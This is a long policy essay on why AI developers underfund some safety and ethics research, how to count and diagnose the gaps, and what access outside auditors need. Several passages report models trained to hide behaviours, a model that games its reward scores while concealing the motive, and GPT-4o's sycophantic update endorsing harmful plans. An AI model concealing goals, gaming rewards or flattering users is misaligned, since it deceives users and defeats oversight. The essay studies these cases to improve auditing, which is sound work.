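# Policy remedies for safety and ethics research that AI companies underprovide

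## Why companies leave some safety and ethics research undone

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, which people who work on AI policy call frontier developers, also do much of the research on whether their models are safe and fair. Safety research includes testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. Ethics research includes studying whether a model treats some groups worse than others, or how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Companies spend heavily on some of these questions and very little on others. Research is *underprovided* when companies have reason to spend less on it, or publish less about it, than its value to the public warrants.

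Governments can respond with anything from grants to legal duties. The appropriate response depends on which research is missing and why the company left it undone.

### Three shortfalls

A safety question may lack a public answer because nobody has done the research, because a company did it but kept the result private, or because a company published a result that nobody else can check.

Companies have little reason, for example, to study accidents between AI systems from different companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the safety papers of three frontier developers and considered how each line of research benefits the company that funds it. They point out that when two companies' systems jointly cause harm, it may not be obvious whom to blame, so studying the problem does little to protect either company's reputation.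 They expected such research to progress slowly without outside money or effort.

Companies also complete some research that they don't publish, sometimes for good reasons. A paper on how a company defends its model against attack also helps attackers. Other reasons are commercial, since a technique that makes a model both safer and more capable is useful to a rival. Some research goes unpublished simply because writing a paper takes work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies may hold back findings that would hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators. Grants don't solve these problems, because the research has already been done. The public instead needs a rule that requires companies to release it or a safe channel for sharing it.

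Outsiders cannot check some company research because they lack the evidence behind it. Only the company holds the logs of users' conversations, the reports of safety incidents, the data it used to adjust the model and its internal test scores. Anthropic, for example, has a tool called Clio that analyses users' conversations while protecting their privacy. Strauss and colleagues complain that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app but leaves out businesses that build on the model. Outsiders could not test that complaint, or any finding from Clio, even with more funding, because they do not have the conversations.

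When there are no papers on a topic, outsiders can't tell whether companies haven't done the research or haven't published it. Delaney and colleagues studied companies' motives partly for this reason. A funder who guesses wrong may pay for a study that a company has already done, though repeating it independently may still be worthwhile if the company would never release its own.

### Benefits the company cannot collect

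Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 40 to society as a whole, including 3 to the company that would pay for it. The study would leave society 30 better off, but the company would lose 7 if it paid the full cost. The company therefore doesn't do the study, and this can happen without anyone there being malicious or short-sighted. A subsidy of slightly more than 7 would change the decision.

Part of the missing 37 goes to competitors and other researchers, who use the result without paying for it. Economists call this a spillover, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how other firms usually free-ride on the discovery. The argument goes back to two papers. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that private markets will buy too little basic science where it is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it. *Economic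 Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explained why research in general has this problem.

Research is risky, and a firm cannot readily insure itself against failure because the insurance would weaken its effort to succeed. Research findings are also hard to own. If a firm discovers that a metal resists heat, Arrow observed, every later use of the metal for that purpose draws on the discovery, as does the next inventor's work on related metals, and no patent law could let the firm charge for all of these uses. Selling the information privately is difficult too, since a buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Once the information exists, supplying it to another user costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is close to zero, which is too low to recover the cost of the research. A firm that manages to charge more can recover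 that cost, but only by keeping the knowledge from people who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose output is used only for more research, and he wanted the money to come from government or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

This reasoning extends easily to AI. A company that finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying can publish the method, which gives it to every competitor, or keep it secret, while competitors' models go on lying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues in general terms that spillovers and large upfront costs probably leave exploratory safety research underfunded, and treats public grants as essential. That is a strong suspicion based on how research usually works, and nobody knows how much future safety work will be exploratory and how much will be routine improvement.

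But competition does not always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms may then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, n is the effective amount of safety data, and β is how easily the model learns. Each extra batch of data therefore removes less risk than the one before.

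In this model, the rival firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each wants an edge over the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Tsoy confines the result to everyday failures such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, and assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful. He also treats safety as something a company buys in batches of data, which fits open-ended research less well. Still, the provider's position is similar to that of the company in the example above.

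The rest of the 37 belongs to people who never bought the product. When someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a woman without her consent, she bears the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and notes that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies coordinate their safety research instead of racing. That would address some of the spillovers among the companies, but it would do less for the woman in the image, because none of them bears her losses.

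### Answers the company would rather not have

Companies also often have a stake in what a study finds. For example, researchers deliberately train small models to show a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness, and call them model organisms, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Delaney and colleagues thought frontier developers might avoid this work. Solid evidence of deception could invite regulation, and a company is more likely to lose a negligence case if there is proof that it knew of the danger.

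Suppose the study that costs 10 also has a one in five chance of uncovering a danger that would then cost the company 50 in damages, new rules and lost sales. The expected loss is 10, so a grant covering the entire cost of the study would still leave the company 7 behind, the same shortfall as with no grant and no danger. A government could offer more than 17, and the company might accept. But the grant would not change which result the company prefers. Even after receiving the money, the company would be 50 better off if a study that could have found the danger missed it, or if the company withheld the report.

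This conflict of interest is a different kind of problem from a spillover. It can also undermine research that companies do willingly. They have good reason to develop tests of their own models, if only to satisfy regulators, but Delaney and colleagues warn that they may design tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. To avoid this conflict, someone outside the company has to run the study or have a right to see the results, or the law has to require the company to do the study and report what it found.

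It is harder to say how strong the conflict is in practice. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to see harms from released systems have economic and reputational reasons to play them down. They point to lawsuits, such as those against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers, and to companies that loosened their rules for chatbots and image tools despite such cases. This pattern is equally consistent with companies avoiding unwelcome answers and with companies being busy with something else. Liability law also affects whether firms look for dangers. A firm has a strong reason to look if it must pay for accidents whether or not it foresaw them, but a reason not to look if it must pay only for dangers it knew about.

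### What companies do well

Companies do not neglect all safety research. Strauss and colleagues, who are critics, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the American universities they tracked.

Much of this work earns back its cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful. Work on robustness, which keeps a model from failing on unfamiliar inputs, opens up markets such as surgery and driving, where customers will not tolerate unexpected behaviour. A reputation for safety also helps a company hire. People in companies sometimes follow their values against the incentives, as when Anthropic's researchers pioneered the work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues left such values out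 of their analysis, reasoning that profit may matter more as the stakes grow. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it means the incentives show only what companies tend to do.

Outsiders may also be better at some subjects. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, suits academics because it does not need the largest models and yields publishable papers. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, came to think his own early account was incomplete for a related reason. He had explained university science by arguing that markets do it badly, without explaining much about what universities do well, which includes making their findings public so that many competing researchers can work from them. On that view, some division of labour between companies and universities would be sensible even if companies had perfect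 incentives.

*Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' study of public funding for computing research, considered several serious theoretical objections to subsidy and still concluded that markets left to themselves will spend too little on new knowledge. But this is a presumption about research in general, so it does not show that any particular question about AI is underfunded.

### How far AI safety is a global public good

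Many statements on international AI policy call AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a good is public if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. A stable climate is the standard example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask how well the term fits AI safety.

Published safety knowledge fits the definition of a public good well. A test for dangerous behaviour, for example, works just as well for one team when another is also using it. The definition does not fit the inputs to that research, such as specialists, research money and compute (the processing power needed to train, run or test models), because what one team uses is unavailable to others. A finding that a company keeps to itself could serve everyone, but the company can exclude them, so economists call it a club good.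 It becomes a public good when the company publishes it.

Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish goods that need a single best effort from goods that depend on the weakest link. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended needs to happen only once, so a funder can back the best team wherever it is. Protection against a careless developer depends on what that developer does, and even excellent research will not help if the developer does not read it.

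Their objections to the label are worth taking seriously. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may excuse the few companies and states that control it. Companies that expect to give their safety advances away may invest less in them. Safety research is also often hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, so competing governments may refuse to share it. The label therefore describes the results of safety research better than it describes who ought to pay for them. When the harm comes from an identifiable company's product, pollution is a closer comparison, because people generally expect the factory, rather than its neighbours, to pay for filters.

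### Who could do the work, and what governments can do

Outside researchers study companies that neither employ nor direct them. Most work in universities, which are free to publish but short of people and compute. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and that those who stay rely on corporate partnerships for compute, which shapes the questions they ask. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR also test frontier models. METR tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and takes compute credits from the companies it works with. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and do or fund research on their risks. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national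 security. Philanthropic funders pay for some of the remaining research; the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation supported the work of Strauss and colleagues. Outside researchers therefore vary in how independent they are, since even those paid by someone else may need a company's compute or consent.

Some remedies supply money or computing power. A levy is a compulsory charge on companies, with the proceeds reserved by law for a stated purpose. A pooled fund collects money from several companies, and a body that none of them controls decides how to spend it. Companies can commit computing power to outside research, a public institute can do studies itself or pay others to do them, and a prize rewards whoever solves a stated problem. Other remedies supply permission or information. A safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their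 accounts. A right of access lets them see company records, including deployment data, which show how people use a released system and how it responds. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Where only the company can run an experiment, the law can require it to do so and report the result.

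## Showing that a gap exists and finding its cause

Before choosing among these remedies, a government has to show that the research is missing and find out why. It can do this in four steps. First, it defines the subject precisely enough that two people would select the same papers. Second, it counts the existing work. Third, it compares that count with an estimate of how much is needed, since some questions need more papers than others. Finally, it asks what researchers would need to do the next study but don't have, which might be money, compute, access to the system or its records, legal protection, or a company's willingness to take part.

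### A count of nine thousand papers

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, so the team gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the two companies' websites.

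They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking", which removed about half of the papers. Using only the titles and abstracts of the rest, a language model identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and put each into one of eight categories. The paper gives three names for this OpenAI model, so anyone repeating the exercise would have to guess which one to use.

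Many of the papers had authors at several institutions, so the team split credit for each paper in proportion to where its authors worked. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities had 3,578. Safety and reliability made up about 17 percent of the company papers and 12 percent of the university papers.

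The shortage appears in the choice of safety questions. Company papers cluster around alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing, most of it before release. Research on ethics and bias comes largely from universities. The team also searched all the papers for eight high-stakes subjects that matter once a product is in use: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as hiring and advertising, misinformation, persuasive or flattering behaviour, factual and coding errors, disclosure, and copyright. These subjects appeared in 67 company papers (4 percent) and 217 university papers (6 percent).

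### What the 4 percent is a share of

These are percentages of all generative AI papers (67 of 1,527 and 217 of 3,578), not of safety papers. The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), makes the denominator clear. Nor can the 67 be divided by the companies' 255 safety papers to get a share of safety research (26 percent), because many of the 67 aren't about safety. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones also count as safety research, and across all eight subjects roughly two in five do. For example, a paper on predicting share prices with a language model would qualify as high-stakes if its abstract contained the word "financial".

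In other ways the search was too strict. Strauss and colleagues list only "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as medical terms, which could miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Their terms for behaviour include "addictive" and "persuasive" but nothing about companionship or loneliness. They report that none of the 22 papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, but with those search terms, the absence of papers on relationships is weak evidence. They also left out system cards, the reports on new models in which companies discuss risks such as persuasion.

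The mix of subjects is more revealing than the total. Factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, account for 1.6 percent of company papers and 0.8 percent of university papers. Misinformation, which largely harms other people, accounts for 0.5 percent of company papers and 1.5 percent of university papers. The numbers are small (only eight company papers cover misinformation), but the pattern is what one would expect if companies neglect harms that don't cost them money.

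### Why universities neglect the same subjects

Universities do only slightly better overall, even though they don't sell chatbots or face product liability, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation.

Companies may still be responsible for part of the universities' neglect, because a company that keeps its users' conversations private to avoid lawsuits also prevents universities from studying them. Strauss and colleagues call for researchers to get access to such data. They also blame intellectual fashion, arguing that concern about future catastrophes drew first the companies and then some academic centres away from present-day products. Lack of access cannot explain all of the neglect, since anyone with an ordinary account can measure how often a chatbot invents a court case, yet fewer than one university paper in a hundred concerned errors of this kind. Lack of money or of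 interest among researchers is a more likely reason that such questions go unstudied.

The sample also leaves out most of academia. Its six American universities are strong in computer science and may be a poor guide to what medical schools elsewhere are doing. The data are getting old too, because the sample ends in March 2025 and the peer-reviewed version that Strauss and colleagues published in *IEEE Access* in 2026 uses the same one.

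### What other counts found

Delaney and colleagues made an earlier, narrower count, which is now mainly of historical interest. It covered technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability and only one was about model organisms. They found none on multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems, or on control, which tries to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

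Their analysis of incentives, which covered reputation, regulation and the usefulness of products, separated subjects that companies had not reached yet from subjects that companies would probably keep avoiding. They expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it worked. They were less hopeful about model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which seeks to build AI whose safety is easier to prove. A low count is more worrying when the incentives suggest that it will stay low. But others may fund a subject that companies avoid. For example, a British government agency had already put £59 million into one form of safety by design.

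Newer figures show much more safety research overall. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* used data to the end of 2023 and found that the field was growing fast but remained a tiny part of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It labelled 2,328 as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. The growth was very uneven. Over the whole period, interpretability had 657 papers, multi-agent safety 45, control nine and model organisms five.

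The larger safety share that Strauss and colleagues found is consistent with these results because the definitions differ. They counted ethics and bias as safety research, whereas the conference count put ethics and fairness in a separate class. Someone worried about discriminatory hiring software could use the broader definition but would learn almost nothing from the narrower one. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps evaluations instead of papers and distinguishes developers' evaluations from third parties'. Evaluations are a better unit for finding out whether outsiders are checking a company's claims.

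### How a count can mislead

Publication counts leave out unpublished work, so they can fall even when a company is doing as much research as before. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite press reports that the company was withholding papers for competitive reasons. Other evidence can help reveal a company's interest in a topic. Delaney and colleagues noticed that DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and that senior people from Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of a foundation for cooperative AI, which suggested more interest than the publication record did.

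Searches also miss papers that are public. A coding error excluded some relevant papers from the first version of Delaney and colleagues' study, which they corrected in September 2024. Their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading too. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. Other relevant papers were left out because their first author worked elsewhere. The rule for assigning papers to companies greatly affects the totals. In the conference count, for example, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107.

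Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. One paper may represent a month's work by two students or a year's work by forty engineers. Dividing credit among authors doesn't fix this, since each paper still counts as one in total. Citations measure attention, and a few famous papers dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues believe their data omit an OpenAI paper on human feedback with about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

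A funder can reduce these errors by reading a sample of the papers that the search excluded and asking specialists which well-known papers are missing. Neither check will uncover what a company has kept secret.

### Deciding how much is enough

In economic terms, there is too little research if the next study would be worth more than it costs. Even a perfectly accurate percentage of papers can't show this. If conferences accepted a thousand more robotics papers, safety's share would fall without anyone doing less safety research.

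Surveys of experts offer a rough substitute. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical subjects for *Expert Survey*, and 53 did. Respondents rated a subject's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They rated its tractability by whether they thought an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the survey team multiplied the averages to get a "promise" score. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents, for instance, scored 4.67 × 4.22, or 19.7 out of 25, from nine ratings on each scale.

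The top score was 21.25, for research on which abilities emerge as models grow, but it came from only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. The survey team also mainly invited people who had written important papers on the subjects, and encouraged them to rate only what they knew well. Specialists will rarely say that their own specialty is unimportant or that $10 million would make no difference to it. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one subject that was both important and tractable. The results are therefore more useful for choosing among technical subjects than for judging how much money the whole field needs.

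They cannot help with some ethical questions. The survey left out social research and governance, and its threshold for harm excludes a chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers slightly lonelier. A funder concerned with these questions could start from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes "downstream impact assessment" in its chapter on assessing risk. Lawsuits are another guide. Strauss and colleagues count nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers but only five papers on copyright in their sample, although courts may need clearer law more than they need more computer science research.

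The benchmark should also fit the budget. O'Brien and colleagues found eight subjects that experts thought important but beyond the reach of $10 million, including protecting a model from theft and working out how it reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) drew on more than 20 experts, who judged which work mattered most and which would achieve most for its cost. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the best value lay in shared tools, testing protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important projects tended to need government action, large partnerships or deep technical research. A small grant programme that funded the most important subjects first could therefore spend all its money and achieve very little.

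### Finding the missing input

Once a shortage looks real, the funder can ask why the next useful study hasn't happened.

| Missing input | Sign that it is the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Money | Researchers have a workable plan that needs only the public product, but nobody will pay for their time. |
| Compute | Researchers have salaries and a suitable model, but too little processing power for the experiment. |
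| Access | The evidence is inside the model or in company records, and the company does not sell or share it. |
| Legal protection | Researchers can already run the test, but fear a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. |
| Willingness | The company has everything it needs for the study, but will not do it or will not release the result. |

A simple check is to imagine supplying one missing input and ask whether the study would then go ahead. Sometimes it would not, because several inputs are missing at once. O'Brien and colleagues also point to a shortage of skilled researchers. Money relieves this shortage slowly because researchers take years to train. Grant applicants have a strong incentive to say that money is the problem, so it is worth finding out what stopped similar projects that had funding.

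### From count to diagnosis: multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety shows how these steps work together. The field covers self-driving cars that fail to cooperate and collide, pricing programs that appear to have colluded on fuel prices, and trading algorithms that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in 2010. A funder might narrow this to harmful interactions between language-model agents built by different companies. That definition leaves out the trading algorithms and most of the older literature.

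Melting Pot shows that Delaney and colleagues' count of zero is too low. The conference count of 45 is more recent but covers a wider subject than the funder's. It also lists each paper under only one topic, so a study of a model colluding with the model that supervises it might appear under oversight. The right number is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to approach the 657 papers on interpretability. On need, O'Brien and colleagues report that multi-agent research consistently ranked high, and they recommend using budgets under $10 million to fund multi-agent testbeds (controlled settings for experiments). Because each subject received so few ratings, this is reasonable support for a modest grant but weak support for a large programme.

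The next step is to find out what stops the work. Outside researchers can buy ordinary access to several companies' models and have the models bargain with one another in a simulated market, so this study does not depend on company records. Companies have little incentive to run it, and Delaney and colleagues note that companies testing their systems together might also face problems under competition law or have to discuss trade secrets. An outside team can avoid both problems. It mainly lacks money for salaries and for running the models, so a grant is a sensible remedy. Before awarding one, the funder should ask DeepMind's multi-agent researchers what they have done but not published.

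The grant would not show how often agents already in use cause such accidents. When one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent, each company may hold only its own side of the record. Researchers would need records from both companies to study those cases.

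## Sorting questions by the access they need

Anyone who designs a remedy has to specify what researchers should be able to see, because different questions require different information. A researcher studying how two companies' agents trade with each other needs both companies' transaction records, while one studying why a chatbot flatters people needs to see how its company trained it. A law that opened transaction records would not help with the study of flattery.

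### Seven levels of access

The levels of access below range from what anyone can buy to what only a company's staff know. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input. A reward signal is a score the model is trained to increase. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training.

| Level | What a researcher can establish | What stays unknown |
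|---|---|---|
| 1. Public product | How the product answers a given request today | Whether an answer comes from the model or from the filters and instructions around it |
| 2. Programming interface with special permissions | How a fixed version behaves over thousands of requests, with filters off or after extra training | What happens inside the model |
| 3. Weights and activations | Which internal features accompany a behaviour, and whether suppressing them stops it | How training produced those features |
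| 4. Training data, reward signals and checkpoints | What the company rewarded, and when in training a behaviour appeared | How real users respond |
| 5. Deployment data and product experiments | How common a behaviour is in real use, and what users do next in the product | What happens to users after they close it |
| 6. Internal-deployment logs and incident records | How models behave in the company's own work, and when staff noticed a fault | Faults that nobody noticed or logged |
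| 7. Documents and staff | What decision-makers knew, and the reasons they gave | Whether those were their real reasons |

A researcher can have a high level of access without the levels below it, for instance by reading training data without having access to the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates access to the model separately from information about it. It also rates time, since good access is of little use to an evaluator who has too little time to use it. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and the UK's AI safety institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the paper proposes three packages that could serve as definitions. The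 smallest combines queries with minimal information, and the largest combines full access to the model with comprehensive information. The scheme is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, which rarely need the records of ordinary users.

### Why queries alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see what happens in between. A single bad answer can prove that a fault exists, but the auditor cannot rule one out from any finite number of good answers without further assumptions.

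An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics can pose as a liberal a thousand times and as a conservative a thousand times, then compare the answers. Even if they match, the model may pander on questions she did not ask. With white-box access, which includes weights and activations, she can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues argue that if the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model does not pander, because a model can hardly adjust its answers to information it does not represent. But the classifier may have been too simple to find the information, and if it succeeds, the model may represent a user's politics without adjusting its answers to them.

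Casper and colleagues have other complaints about black-box audits. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who cannot retrain a model may miss abilities that safety training has hidden but that retraining on a few harmful examples can restore. Auditors also cannot trace a fault to the decision that caused it just by querying the model. For that, they need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Casper and colleagues also want every audit to state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a clean result.

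In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked how little access third-party researchers need. They classified 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 relied on models that the researchers' own organisations had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models. Simple queries were enough for many evaluations, but interpretability work usually required inspecting and altering a model's internals.

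Seven of the researchers, all at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Missing information also undermined finished work. One author explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer had not.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", a programming interface with more permissions than the commercial one. Researchers would get stable model versions, the probabilities a model assigns to each word, and basic facts about training. They could also retrain a model and compare related models. The company would keep the weights. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommended stable versions, as well as an independent body to mediate access.

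*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit, because they show how the system actually behaves and work on any kind of model. An auditor who studied only a model's activations could describe its inner workings in detail without knowing what it tells its users.

### Experiments on deeper access

Two experiments have since tested how much deeper access helps. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the behaviour was right.

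With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 percent by having a second AI model write many varied snippets of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. One of them, which pushed the target towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because it produced false confessions of faults. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

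This is good evidence that deeper access does not automatically produce better audits, but weaker evidence that outsiders can audit adequately with only the public product. The three best tools all need control over the raw text around a conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not allow, so they belong at the second level. The investigator was also a small model, and a skilled person might learn more from the same activations. Sheshadri and colleagues add that they planted the behaviours with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than accidental faults do.

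The other experiment suggests that training data can matter more than activations. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed would earn a high score in training, and to hide this motive. For example, it believed that recipes scored better with chocolate, so it added chocolate to sushi recipes. Three of four other teams worked out what was wrong, and only the team without the training data failed.

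The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. By browsing features in the model's activations, it found the documents that had taught the model about scoring. Anthropic later found those documents just as well with an ordinary search of the training data by meaning. The activations did help connect the documents to a particular omelette recipe, whereas searching with the recipe turned up only other recipes. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, especially since a real fault may not come from one small batch of documents. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, so lack of access to the training data may not fully explain why one team failed.

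### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

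Anyone with the public product could see the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT supplied them. A researcher could have measured how often ChatGPT approved of bad plans by writing 200 messages that described such plans, sending each one several times and counting the approvals. The resulting rate would have applied only to those 200 messages, which may not resemble what people really send. She would also have had to work fast, because that version of ChatGPT disappeared within days.

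With a research interface that kept both versions, she would not have had to rush. She could have sent the same messages to the old and new models and measured the difference. She could also have removed the standing instructions to see how much of the flattery came from them. With the weights, she could have looked for signs that the model internally represented a plan as bad while praising it, which would distinguish flattery from error. She still would not have known why the new version behaved differently.

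In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a blunt answer 8 and a flattering answer 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the blunt answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the blunt answer's combined score is 8 − 3w and the flattering answer's is 6 + 3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. A company could therefore raise w modestly, see no harm in either signal alone, and still reverse which answer its training favours. Outsiders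 cannot work out w from the model's answers, and OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To learn how much each one contributed to the flattery, someone would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. OpenAI's account doesn't describe such an experiment.

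Before the launch, OpenAI also ran an A/B test. It gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. An outside researcher with these records could check whether ratings rose most where the answers were most flattering, but not whether anyone later acted on bad advice, because the test measured only what people did in ChatGPT.

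OpenAI's expert testers had tried the model before launch, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Their notes and the incident records from that weekend would show how many people objected, how strongly, and when the company understood the problem. Logs of internal deployment matter less here, because the harm fell on the public. They matter more when a company uses its models to write its own code, possibly including a model that outsiders cannot use. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, warns that this gap in access between insiders and outsiders may widen.

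Only people at OpenAI could explain the decision to launch. The company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The test results were good but the testers were uneasy, and the company went with the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The public knows this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said little more about the cause than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account OpenAI published three days later.

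*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Even OpenAI's fuller account leaves out a good deal, including these emails. To learn whether anyone thought of them when deciding to launch, researchers would have to ask the people who were there.

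### Four groups of questions

The case contains four kinds of question, and each calls for a different remedy.

- Outsiders can answer some questions now. They can measure whether today's ChatGPT approves of bad plans more often than its rivals do, and need at most money and legal protection.
- They could answer others if the company granted access to evidence it already has. OpenAI's records could show whether flattering answers earned more thumbs-up.
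- Some answers will exist only if the company runs an experiment or starts keeping a record. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o would have become so flattering without the thumbs signal, because finding out means training it again.
- Other answers exist only in people's memories. If nobody wrote down why the testers' doubts did not stop the launch, researchers have to ask the people who made the decision.

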